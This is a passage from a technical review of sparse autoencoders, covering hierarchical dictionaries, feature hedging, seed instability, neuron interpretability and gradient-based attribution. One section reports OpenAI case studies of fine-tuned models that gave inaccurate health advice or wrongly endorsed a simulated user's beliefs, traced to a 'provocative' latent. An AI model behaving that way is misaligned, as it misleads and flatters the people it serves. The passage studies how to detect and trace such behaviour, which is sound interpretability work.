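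Matryoshka SAEs also performed best when the trees were up to six levels deep. They did less well when very few latents were active, because many of their latents then almost never activated. When the strengths of concepts varied widely, an ordinary SAE with an L1 penalty found the most accurate directions.

The benchmark did not include the hierarchical SAE, Tree SAE or multi-budget training. It also assumes that every concept is a single direction, so it can't assess concepts that need a block of directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe passing it as a minimum requirement, since a design that fails when its own assumptions hold is unlikely to succeed on a real network.

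### Whether the trees come from the model

The experimenters built the trees in the benchmark. In a real network, however, a good reconstruction is not evidence for a tree, because the animal and dog activations fit equally well at every $\delta$.

One latent can be defined as the parent of another if it is active whenever the other is, but Cao and colleagues show that this definition often links unrelated concepts. One latent responded mainly to time words such as "today" and "morning". Two of its children were special cases of this, but a third responded to "Republican" and "Democrat", and counted as a child only because the time latent was also weakly active on those words. Another latent had no clear meaning but was the parent of many others because it was active on 20% of all tokens.

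They also require both the parent's and the child's directions to align with the direction of the child's concept, which they estimate with a linear probe. By this standard, Tree SAEs contained considerably more valid pairs than the other designs. However, the Tree SAE training objective encourages this alignment, and the probe learns to predict when the child latent is active. The test therefore measures whether a pair is coherent within the dictionary, and is weaker evidence that the network itself uses the two concepts as parent and child. Some pairs in the trained trees still failed the test.

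A tree may also be the wrong structure for a dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues drew trees by linking similar latents across SAEs of increasing size, and found that many latents had more than one possible parent. They kept only the most similar parent to make the drawings readable, and they warn against treating the trees as a complete picture of the model. "Lily", for example, is both a girl's name and a flower, so a Tree SAE or hierarchical SAE has to place it under one parent or represent it twice.

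Trees that reflect the model's own structure should also reappear when someone retrains the dictionary. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that Matryoshka training doesn't guarantee this, since the useful latents may differ between training runs and sparsity levels.

The geometry that Park and colleagues found is better evidence that models represent some hierarchies, because it doesn't depend on an SAE. But it supports the general pattern, not any particular link in a learned tree. To test a link, one could remove only the "animal" direction from the activation at a dog token, then check whether the model stops treating the subject as an animal but still recognises the breed. The ablations on the word "short" come close to this test, because they showed that later layers get the general concept from the specific latent's direction. There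 seem to be no published tests of this kind for whole trees.

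## Distributed representations and correlated concepts

Structured sparsity organises the directions in a dictionary into blocks or trees. An attribution is faithful only if those directions also match the network's concepts and each strength comes from the concept it is supposed to measure. Overlapping directions and correlated concepts can undermine both conditions.

### How one concept appears in another's score

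Suppose a network represents legal language by the direction $d_1$ and medical language by $d_2$, both of length 1, with a cosine of 0.15 between them. If the two concepts have strengths $c_1$ and $c_2$, projecting the activation onto each direction gives the readings

$$r_1 = c_1 + 0.15\,c_2, \qquad r_2 = c_2 + 0.15\,c_1 .$$

A purely medical text with $c_2 = 8$ still has a legal reading of 1.2. If a later layer raises some output by one unit per unit of activation along $d_1$, the medical text raises that output by 1.2. Attribution based on projections would wrongly assign this increase to legal language. Ablation would not reveal the mistake, because removing everything along $d_1$ lowers the output by the predicted 1.2 and reduces the medical reading only from 8 to 7.82.

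Someone who knows both directions can undo the mixing by solving the two equations:

$$c_1 = \frac{r_1 - 0.15\,r_2}{1 - 0.15^2} = \frac{1.2 - 1.2}{0.9775} = 0 .$$

When there are more concepts than dimensions, separating them also requires assuming that only a few are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate them with one linear step followed by a threshold. A threshold of 1.5 would remove the false reading of 1.2, but it would also miss real legal language at a strength of 1.

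Small overlaps between concept directions add up. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of magnitude about 0.036. With 60 other concepts active at strength 1, their combined effect on one reading has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{60} \times 0.036 \approx 0.28$. If those concepts are independent of legal language, they shift its average reading equally on legal and other texts, and a constant offset can correct for that. But if 80% of legal texts, and no others, also contain medical language at strength 4, and the medical and legal directions have a cosine of 0.15, the reading on legal texts is 0.48 too high on average, and no constant offset can correct it.

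The effects of overlap also appear in the weights of a trained network. In August 2026, the Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* described a one-layer model from the AI company Anthropic. The model has 4,096 possible output tokens but passes information between its parts through only 256 dimensions. Multiplying the weights along a path gives the direct effect of each input token on each output token. For the token "IN", as in ACETYLCHOLINE, the largest of these effects favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection made the prediction worse whenever it affected the output, but it rarely had much influence because other paths outweighed it. Ranking the connections by their effect on the final output instead of their size moved "utions" down the list and the correct "E" up to second place. For other parts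 of the model, some harmful connections still ranked high.

### Feature hedging

Feature hedging makes the directions in the dictionary wrong, whereas interference can occur even when every direction is right. To isolate hedging, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single latent in *Feature Hedging*, using activations that contained two concepts, $f_1$ and $f_2$. The concepts had perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions, so they did not interfere. $f_1$ was present 25% of the time, and the researchers varied how often $f_2$ accompanied it.

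| Relation | $f_2$ present when $f_1$ is | $f_2$ present when $f_1$ isn't | Part of $f_2$ in the latent | Does a stronger L1 penalty help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | None | Not needed |
| Hierarchy | 20% | 0% | Positive | No |
| Positive correlation | 20% | 10% | Positive | Yes |
| Anti-correlation | 10% | 20% | Negative | No |

The reconstruction error explains this pattern. The decoder adds a constant offset to every reconstruction, which can represent the average amount of $f_2$ when the latent is off. In the independent case, the learned offset contained $f_2$ at a strength of 0.2, the concept's frequency. The latent only has to add the difference in the average amount of $f_2$ when $f_1$ is present. If the latent responded only to $f_1$, the best amount of $f_2$ in its direction would be the first percentage in the table minus the second, which is 0, 0.2, 0.1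 and −0.1 for the four rows.

In the hierarchy, the measured amount of $f_2$ was about a quarter of the amount of $f_1$, slightly more than 0.2 because the encoder tilts as well. The frequencies match those of the earlier animal and dog example. For a latent at an angle $\theta$ from $f_1$, the average squared error is

$$0.30 - 0.20\cos^2\theta - 0.05\,(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2 .$$

The error is lowest at about $\theta = 13°$, where $\tan 2\theta = 0.5$ and the ratio of $f_2$ to $f_1$ is 0.24. It is 0.038 there, compared with 0.050 for a latent that represents $f_1$ exactly, so training favors the wrong direction.

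A stronger L1 penalty doesn't fix this, because it penalises only the latent's activity. In the hierarchy, $f_2$ never occurs without $f_1$, so tilting the latent doesn't make it active more often. Adding a penalty of 0.1 to the error formula changes the best angle by only about a tenth of a degree, and in the wrong direction. With anti-correlation, the negative part makes the latent less active, so the penalty doesn't discourage it. Tilting makes the latent active on additional examples, those with $f_2$ alone, only when the correlation is positive. In that case, the latent hedged at an L1 coefficient of 0.001 but learned $f_1$ correctly at 0.1.

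Adding a second latent eliminates hedging between correlated or anti-correlated concepts. If the concepts form a hierarchy, however, the second latent replaces hedging with absorption. Larger dictionaries reduce hedging but worsen absorption.

To measure hedging in Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. They measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones, relative to a copy trained without the additions, and subtracted the movement along random directions. Hedging was far worse in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but it still occurred at 65,536. In one case, adding one latent, which came to respond to stylesheet links in web pages, removed part of that concept from an existing latent for "rel", an HTML attribute that such links use.

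The early prefixes of a Matryoshka SAE are small dictionaries, which leads to hedging. For a parent concept and its child, hedging adds the child's direction to the parent latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts it. Chanin and colleagues therefore gave the smaller prefixes less weight in the loss, so that the two errors partly cancelled. With one parent and three children in artificial data, a weight of 0.25 on the inner prefix gave almost perfect latents. On Gemma-2-2B, giving each prefix about three quarters of the weight of the next larger one beat both the ordinary SAE and the standard Matryoshka SAE on several benchmarks, although higher weights did better on one benchmark. They also showed that a single weight cannot always balance the two errors for every parent and child.

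### What grouping can and cannot repair

A two-dimensional block that covers both concepts can represent any combination of them, so hedging gives no advantage. Its total contribution is right whether the concepts overlap, occur together or exclude each other. In the medical text, a block for legal and medical language would correctly receive the whole 1.2. However, the block's axes are arbitrary, so its score doesn't show that medical language was responsible. Dividing the score between the concepts requires further evidence, as it does for correlated input variables.

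Grouping doesn't remove interference from concepts outside the block and can increase it. A block with $b$ of the $n$ dimensions captures, on average, a fraction $b/n$ of the squared length of an unrelated direction. In 768 dimensions, a single latent picks up about 0.036 of an unrelated concept's strength, and a block of four picks up about 0.072. Minimising reconstruction error causes hedging, and block dictionaries also minimise it, so a dictionary with too few blocks for its concepts should hedge as well.

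### The diffuse phase

Absorption and hedging are errors in latents that roughly match a concept. Plascencia found conditions in which few latents match a concept even roughly (*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, September 2026). The experiment follows a protocol from the MAIS research agenda for testing when an SAE recovers known concepts and when it merges them.

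Plascencia trained ordinary SAEs, with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, on 262,144 artificial activations. The activations had 64 dimensions and contained 256 concepts with random directions. Each concept was present 1/32 of the time, so about eight were active at once, with strengths between 1 and 2. In a chosen share of 128 pairs, one concept could appear only when the other did. Plascencia counted the concepts as recovered only if each had its own latent with a cosine of at least 0.95 with its direction, and counted two concepts as merged only if a latent pointed along a combination of them.

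None of 200 SAEs, trained under ten combinations of settings, recovered the dictionary or merged any concepts. Only 215 of 51,200 possible matches between a concept and a latent reached the required cosine, or 0.4%. These are the averages for four of the combinations, all with half the pairs nested:

| Latents | L1 penalty | Median best cosine | Concepts matched | Latents active at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
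| 256 | 0.001 | 0.57 | 0.1% | 78 |
| 256 | 0.003 | 0.73 | 0.5% | 115 |
| 256 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.0% | 122 |
| 512 | 0.001 | 0.71 | 3.6% | 120 |

A set of 256 random directions would have a median best cosine of about 0.34, so training did move the latents towards the concepts, but they remained far from them. The SAEs reconstructed the activations with errors of roughly 0.1% of the signal or less, but almost any dictionary can do this with as many active latents as they used. In every combination, the average number of active latents, counting even extremely weak activity, exceeded the 64 dimensions. Plascencia calls this outcome the *diffuse phase*.

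Doubling the training time raised the median cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729. Training on small random batches, as is usual for SAEs, gave much the same result about 64 times faster. This made it practical to train 3,300 more SAEs covering all 165 planned combinations. Again, none recovered the dictionary and none merged concepts, though a third of them had only 128 latents, too few to recover the dictionary. Nesting had little effect, even when every concept belonged to a nested pair. But nesting also made the dependent concepts much rarer, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of nesting from that of rarity.

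Plascencia cites theoretical arguments that sparse coding can, in principle, recover concepts from superposition, and describes the results as the gap between that possibility and what training achieves. But the experiment measures only what training achieves, because it did not run exact sparse coding on the same data. It shows that an SAE can have very low reconstruction error and almost no correct latents, but not how often real SAEs fail this way. It used one set of random directions and one type of SAE, with many active concepts for so few dimensions, and other SAE designs found far better matches on SynthSAEBench.

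### Solving for each activation separately

A direct comparison with sparse coding comes from Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*. Their artificial activations had 768 dimensions, between 3,072 and 12,288 concepts, and about 60 concepts active at once. After training SAEs, they kept each dictionary fixed and solved for the strengths again, separately for each activation, by alternating the gradient and shrinkage steps of the lasso. These are the results when all concepts were equally common:

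| SAE | Concepts | Match of directions | Match of strengths, encoder | Match of strengths, solved separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| ReLU | 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| TopK | 12,288 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Even when the directions are right, the encoder's strengths are noticeably wrong, and solving for the strengths separately for each activation fixes most of the error. An attribution that multiplies a latent's strength by its effect includes the encoder's error. Better strengths hardly help if the directions are wrong. For 12,288 concepts, the dictionary from a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents, scores 0.18, little better than the roughly 0.14 expected from random directions.

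Choi and colleagues therefore remove the encoder. Their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), solves for the strengths before each dictionary update. It then refits the nonzero strengths without the penalty, to undo the shrinkage, and discourages near-duplicate directions from being active together. It recovered both directions and strengths almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings, so the information was recoverable there, and the SAEs failed because of how they learn.

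The method solves an optimisation problem for every activation, which takes much more computation than running an encoder. The artificial concepts also occurred independently of one another, so the near-perfect recovery doesn't show that ConSDL avoids hedging or absorption.

### Dictionaries that change with the seed

Without a list of true concepts, researchers can at least check whether an SAE learns the same latents when retrained with a different random seed. Often it doesn't. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that only 30% of latents recurred across seeds in an SAE with 131,000 latents for the language model Llama 3 8B. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a useful way to divide up the activations but not a definitive list of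 the features a model uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents each, and measured how often individual latents reappeared across them. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. This threshold is fairly loose, since a cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45°. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most latents reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none.

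The unstable latents were less important individually. Removing four times as many of them as stable ones reduced the explained variance far less and harmed GPT-2's predictions less. They were also active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones), and their automatic descriptions more often referred to fragments of words. An attribution to an unstable latent may therefore matter less to an average output, although a rare anomaly could still depend on one.

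Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents of different SAEs span similar subspaces, though their individual directions differ. They conclude that the SAEs often represent the same region with different axes. If so, blocks are a natural remedy, since rotating the axes within a block leaves the block unchanged. But the directions of the unstable latents have an effective rank of about 60% of all dimensions, whereas useful blocks have perhaps two to six dimensions. A random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would already capture about 60% of a random direction's squared length. So the finding makes seed-independent groups more plausible but doesn't identify them. Block dictionaries have also shown seed dependence.

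Other remedies work on single directions. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several SAEs, built a new dictionary from the ones most likely to reappear, and briefly tuned it. The new dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. *Aligned Training* (2026) ties each latent's encoder direction to its decoder direction, which made both ReLU and TopK SAEs more consistent. On four vision and language models, ConSDL improved agreement across seeds by 17.6% for directions and 35.9% for strengths, compared with the average of six SAE designs.

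Across the artificial settings, dictionaries that agreed between seeds tended to match the true concepts, with a correlation of 0.90, but the concepts in those settings were independent. When concepts are correlated, hedging and absorption both lower the training loss, so every seed may well make the same mistake. Comparing seeds is therefore more useful for identifying arbitrary latents than for confirming true ones.

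### Unexplained activation and random baselines

Even a reproducible dictionary leaves part of each activation unexplained. The Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs compared earlier left almost a third of the variance unexplained. Bushnaq (2024) argued in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that the usual metric, the share of the model's loss recovered, understates such gaps. The last small improvements in a language model's loss require most of its training compute. Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The estimate relied on extrapolation, and SAEs have since changed.

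Chanin and colleagues cite work by Engels and colleagues suggesting that SAE errors can have nonlinear structure, and if so, adding more latents might not remove them. The cause of an anomalous output may lie in these errors, because rare concepts contribute little to average reconstruction error and are the easiest for a dictionary to omit. Treating the SAE error as one extra component with its own score at least shows how much of the effect the latents don't explain.

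Random baselines test whether the explained part reflects anything the network learned. Gerasimov and colleagues note that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights can still receive plausible automatic explanations. A random network may simply pass on structure already present in the text. A convincing label for a latent is therefore not evidence of a learned computation, and the same caution should apply to blocks. For causal claims, the baseline is a random direction or subspace of the same size, like those Dalili and Mahdavi used when they removed the weekday and month blocks.

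### The dispute over neurons

Many of these problems would matter less if researchers didn't need a learned dictionary. A transformer's layers share a running vector, the *residual stream*, which each layer reads and adds to. In the MLP layers, each hidden unit, or *neuron*, computes a number, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the stream. The standard view is that a typical neuron responds to several unrelated concepts because of superposition, so researchers need something like an SAE to separate them.

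*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) disputed this. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, co-discovered one of the original examples of superposition and now considers it a misreading. Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation separately, and estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B roughly 90% of these have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures turned out to be extensions of one idea. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

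Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and warns that the percentage depends on what counts as one job and how much weak activity is included. If the estimate is about right, investigators could score neurons directly. Neurons are part of the model, so they don't change when someone retrains a dictionary. Groups would still be useful, because even though each curve neuron in InceptionV1 is easy to interpret, it took a learned block to represent every orientation as one concept. The groups would then combine existing neurons without having to disentangle them first.

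The technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few specialised subnetworks called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one role, or one that was far more important than the rest. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, but the comparison passages were random text, which is often easy to tell apart from a neuron's usual subject. Using the description to simulate the neuron token by token repaired 73% of the restorable damage from ablating it.

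*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Under Tigges and colleagues' rule, their model kept about 18% of its active neurons, rather than 7.8%, when the count included an always-active expert they had left untouched. These figures measure how many neurons a model needs, not what each one does, so they don't contradict the claim that a neuron has one job. But nobody can read an attribution with 286,000 entries, so clean neurons would make grouping more necessary for readability.

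In November, Anthropic published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which examines what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron can still respond to more than one subject. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, one neuron adds "John" both when the answer is the Gospel writer and when it is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron makes the same contribution in contexts that have little in common, which may explain why descriptions based only on what activates a neuron look incoherent.

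They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of them related to the fact. A fact can therefore be distributed across neurons even when the neurons are readable, and a score for any single neuron would understate the fact's role. This is another reason to score neurons in groups, but the useful groups would contain neurons that work together on one fact, whether or not their directions form a compact subspace. In practical tests, Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) found that selected neurons steered behaviour about as well as trained methods. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

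The two views may describe different parts of the network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because compression is more necessary in the stream and partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. The tiny Anthropic model fits this account, because its unhelpful connection from "IN" to "utions" ran through the residual stream. On this view, an investigator could score MLP neurons without a dictionary but would still need learned directions, and perhaps learned groups, to explain residual stream activations. Most of the dictionaries discussed so far decompose residual stream activations.

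A later layer can treat the same direction differently at different strengths. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one steering vector that produced four different behaviours when added at four different strengths, and two vectors that each steered one task but steered an unrelated one when added together. Hewitt found these vectors by optimisation, so they don't show that ordinary concept directions behave this way. In a block, similarly, points along the same line from the centre may not represent the same concept at different strengths. This is another reason not to rely on steering with large multiples to explain an output in which a latent or block was only slightly active.

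## Tracing an anomalous output to learned components

The chat model that gave inaccurate health information produced both acceptable and misaligned replies to some prompts. Ablating latents one at a time would show which ones made the misaligned reply more likely, but Dupre la Tour and Mossing at OpenAI would need to run the model separately for each of the two million latents in their usual sparse autoencoder (SAE). They instead use a gradient to estimate the effects of all the ablations at once.

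### From ablation to a gradient

Let $a_t$ be the activation at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar a$ the average activation over many prompts, and $d_i$ the direction of latent $i$, with length 1. Let $L$ be the model's loss on the reply, which is the negative logarithm of the reply's probability. *Mean ablation* sets the part of $a_t$ that lies along $d_i$ to its average value, so it changes the activation by $-\big((a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i\big)\,d_i$. To first order, the loss changes by the product of this vector and the gradient $g_t = \nabla_{a_t} L$:

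$$\Delta L_{i,t} \;\approx\; \delta_{i,t} = -(g_t\cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i\big).$$

A positive score means the latent made the reply more likely, since removing it would raise the loss. The score is large only if the loss is sensitive to the latent's direction and the activation along that direction differs from its average. One backward pass gives $g_t$ at every token, and scoring each latent then takes only a few multiplications. The latent's overall score is the average of its scores over the prompt's tokens.

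The estimate is accurate only if the gradient stays roughly constant between the original activation and the ablated one. Suppose the loss depends on the projection $u = a_t\cdot d_i$ as $\log(1+e^{-u})$, which is the loss of a yes-or-no prediction with log-odds $u$. At $u = 5$, the model gives the correct answer a probability of 99.3%, and the slope is only −0.0067. The formula therefore predicts that setting $u$ to zero would raise the loss by 0.03, but the true increase is 0.69. Slope-based scores for input variables fail in the same way, and integrated gradients again helps but requires several gradient evaluations. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) compared the two methods when searching for circuits, the parts of a model that carry out a particular task. Circuits found with the plain approximation were less faithful than those found with integrated gradients, even though both consisted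 mostly of components already identified by earlier interventions. Dupre la Tour and Mossing used the plain approximation.

### Two replies to the same prompt

A misaligned reply about medicine is also a reply in English and a reply about medicine. Latents for English and for medicine make it more likely, so they can score highly without having anything to do with the misalignment. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore subtract the scores for an acceptable reply $C'$ to the same prompt from those for the misaligned reply $C$. The activations over the prompt are identical in both cases, because the model processes the prompt before it writes anything, so only the gradients differ:

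$$\delta_{i,t}^{C}-\delta_{i,t}^{C'} = -\big((g_t^{C}-g_t^{C'})\cdot d_i\big)\,\big((a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i\big).$$

The difference between a latent's scores for the two replies estimates how much ablating the latent would shift the log-odds from the misaligned reply towards the acceptable one. For example, a medical latent that scores 4.0 for the misaligned reply and 3.8 for the acceptable one has a difference of 0.2. A latent that scores 1.5 and −0.5 has a difference of 2, so it ranks far above the medical latent.

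The researchers then average the differences over many prompts to reduce noise. They can do this because a latent has the same direction in every prompt, whereas the tenth word of one prompt is unrelated to the tenth word of another. They also recommend using replies that the model itself produced, because an attribution for text from another source would explain how the model could have written something it never wrote.

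The formula covers only the prompt's tokens, so a latent that first becomes active during the reply gets no score, however much it influences what follows.

### One latent behind two kinds of misbehaviour

The first of OpenAI's two case studies, published in December 2025, used 35 pairs of replies from the model trained on inaccurate health information. The second used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes wrongly endorsed a simulated user's beliefs. In each study, Dupre la Tour and Mossing selected the 100 latents with the largest average difference. In the first study, many of the top latents had directions close to those the model uses for output words such as "outrage", "fraudulent" and "immoral".

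To check these latents, the researchers steered with each one, subtracting it from the misbehaving model or adding it to a separate, well-behaved model. GPT-5 graded the new replies. They did the same for 100 latents chosen by an older method, which picks those whose average activity differs most between the two models. In both studies, the attribution list contained more latents that changed the behaviour, in either direction, and the average change was larger. This makes sense because further training can alter a latent's activity for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. Attribution also works without the closely related second model that the older method needs for comparison.

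The same latent ranked first in both attribution lists. Adding it to the well-behaved model raised misaligned behaviour by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, more than any other latent in either list. It was most active on heated political argument in ordinary web text, and steering with it produced aggressive and inflammatory replies. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature.

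They found it surprising that two such different faults shared a latent. Both kinds of bad reply may simply be more extreme in tone than acceptable replies to the same prompts. The latent would then be a cause of both without representing anything like an intention to mislead.

### Scoring a block

The formula extends to a block of directions. The rest of this derivation follows from the formula alone and is not an experimental result. Let the block's directions be perpendicular and of length 1, let $c$ be the block's contribution relative to its average, and let $\gamma$ be the loss gradient, both in the block's own coordinates. Mean ablation changes the activation by $-c$ within the block, so the score is

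$$\delta_{\text{block}} = -\gamma\cdot c .$$

Only a block's total score is meaningful, because the axes within the block are arbitrary. For example, if the contribution is $(3, 1)$ and the gradient is $(-2, 5)$, the first coordinate scores $-(-2)(3) = +6$ and the second scores $-(5)(1) = -5$, for a total of 1. The block seems to contain a strong cause of the reply and an almost equally strong obstacle to it. If we rotate the axes so that the first one runs through the contribution, the contribution becomes $(3.16, 0)$, the gradient along that axis is −0.32, and the two coordinates score +1 and 0. The apparent obstacle has disappeared, although neither the activation nor the model has changed. Depending on the rotation, the first coordinate can score anything from about −8 to 9, while the total remains 1.

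A block with a small total can still be important. In this example the total is small because the gradient is almost perpendicular to the contribution. Removing the block, a move of 3.16 units, would change the loss by about 1, but moving just one unit sideways would change it by about 5.4. If the block represents weekdays, removing it tests whether it mattered that a weekday was present, while a sideways move tests whether it mattered that the day was Monday. The second test is more useful if the anomalous output is an appointment on the wrong day. The baseline should then be the point $c'$ for the right day instead of the average, and the score is $-\gamma\cdot(c-c')$.

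Adding up the individual scores of ordinary latents gives a valid score for the group if each score uses the latent's actual contribution to the activation. Dupre la Tour and Mossing's formula uses projections instead, so adding its scores works only if the latents' directions are perpendicular. If two latents had the same direction, each would be given the full effect of removing it, and their sum would be twice the correct value.

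A direct test of block scores would compare each block's score with the effect of ablating it, across many blocks. Researchers have ablated blocks for weekdays and months, as described earlier, but without first predicting the effects from gradients. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) comes closer to this test. It sums the influence of latents that share a concept and intervenes on them together. As a control, it intervenes on the same number of random latents in each layer, drawn from outside all the concept groups. Block scores would need a similar control, because blocks with longer contributions will tend to have larger scores by chance.

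### Shapley values of latents

Shapley values can also score latents. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared such scores with the effects of interventions. They used film reviews, the small language model GPT-2, and an SAE with 32,768 latents. They trained a probe to predict from the latents whether a review was positive, then used SHAP to score each latent's contribution to the probe's prediction. To measure a latent's true effect, they changed it inside GPT-2 and recorded how much this shifted the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

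The main comparison covered the 116 latents that the probe used and that were active on at least 5% of reviews. The table gives rank correlations between average scores and the effects of steering. The first column is computed without signs, and the second shows how well the score predicts which way the output moves.

| Probe | Score | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | 0.26 | −0.05 |
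| Linear | Probe weight | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Small network | SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Small network | Integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |

SHAP weakly predicted the size of effects but did not predict their direction. With the small network as the probe, SHAP and two gradient methods agreed with one another much more (0.42 to 0.80) than any of them agreed with the interventions. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that their attributions are correct.

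The average scores failed to predict direction probably more because of the averaging than because of Shapley values. For a linear probe, a latent's average score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its mean activity in the test reviews and in a background sample of 100 reviews. Both sets come from the same collection, so the difference is mostly sampling error, and its sign is close to random. The probe's weight alone did predict direction. Scores for single reviews also avoid this problem and predict direction better than the average scores, but still very weakly. Among the latents active in a given review, the single-review scores had an average correlation with the direction of the effect of 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the network, compared with −0.31 and −0.44 for the average scores.

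In another experiment, the researchers edited sentences to change their sentiment, so that they knew the cause of each change. They made two kinds of edit, with 100 sentences for each. When they added a clause such as "it was wonderful", SHAP scores distinguished the latents whose activity had changed from random others with an accuracy of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted the only emotional word in a sentence, the accuracy was 0.52. Xie and Al-Moubayed suspect that a deletion changes many latents slightly. Another reason may be that a deletion leaves some of the relevant latents switched off, so they are hard to find from those still active.

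These results deserve caution because the study covers one small model, one layer and one task. When ten random samples of 20 latents replaced the full set of 116, none of the 150 tests stayed significant after correction for multiple testing. The scores explain the probe, while the interventions measure effects on GPT-2, and the two may use the same latents differently. OpenAI's method avoids this mismatch because it takes the gradient of the language model's own loss.

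### Latents in attribution maps for images

In vision transformers, latents can help to improve a map of important image patches instead of forming the explanation themselves. Šula (2026), in *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, started from TransMM, an established method that combines a network's attention weights with their gradients. For each patch $t$, Šula multiplied every latent's strength $z_{t,k}$ by the gradient along its direction $d_k$ and added up the results:

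$$s_t = \sum_k (g_t\cdot d_k)\,z_{t,k}.$$

The method subtracts the median from these sums, rescales them to $\hat s_t$, and multiplies the attention to each patch by $c^{\tanh(\kappa \hat s_t)}$. With $c = 10$, this factor lies between 0.1 and 10 and equals 1 for a patch whose sum equals the median.

In one test, Šula replaced random sets of 20 patches with an average value and correlated the change in output with each set's total score. As a control, Šula randomly reassigned the directions among the latents.

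| Images | TransMM alone | With latents | With shuffled directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.309 | 0.442 | 0.319 |
| Endoscopy | 0.479 | 0.525 | 0.480 |
| Photographs | 0.314 | 0.358 | 0.250 |

Two other measures also improved on all three datasets, although the gain on a deletion test was not significant for endoscopy. On a validation set, using only the latents' strengths gave small gains, while using only the gradients generally gave none.

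Šula concludes that the meaning of the latents is essential. The algebra in a later paper on the method, *Faithful Attribution in Vision Transformers via Feature-Gradient Gating*, suggests otherwise. The gradient $g_t$ is the same for every latent, so it moves outside the sum:

$$s_t = g_t\cdot\sum_k z_{t,k}\,d_k = g_t\cdot\hat a_t,$$

ignoring the decoder's constant offset. The patch score is the gradient times the SAE's reconstruction. Any other dictionary with the same reconstruction would give the same map, whether it consisted of correct concepts, wrong ones or blocks. Shuffling the directions ruins the reconstruction along with the meanings, so the control cannot separate the two. A comparison with $g_t\cdot a_t$, which needs no SAE, would show what the SAE adds. The difference may be small, since the paper's SAEs explained between 91% and 99% of the variance in each layer. Some of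 them also had more than 2,000 latents active per patch, far too many for a person to read.

Even when a latent clearly affects the output, the patch where it is active may not contain what activated it, because attention mixes information from the whole image. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) traced the activity of latents back to the input and often found the cause elsewhere in the image. One latent that seemed to respond to open mouths also needed eyes and a nose, and represented a roaring face. A full explanation of an output therefore requires attributing the output to the latent and the latent to the image.

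### Attribution graphs

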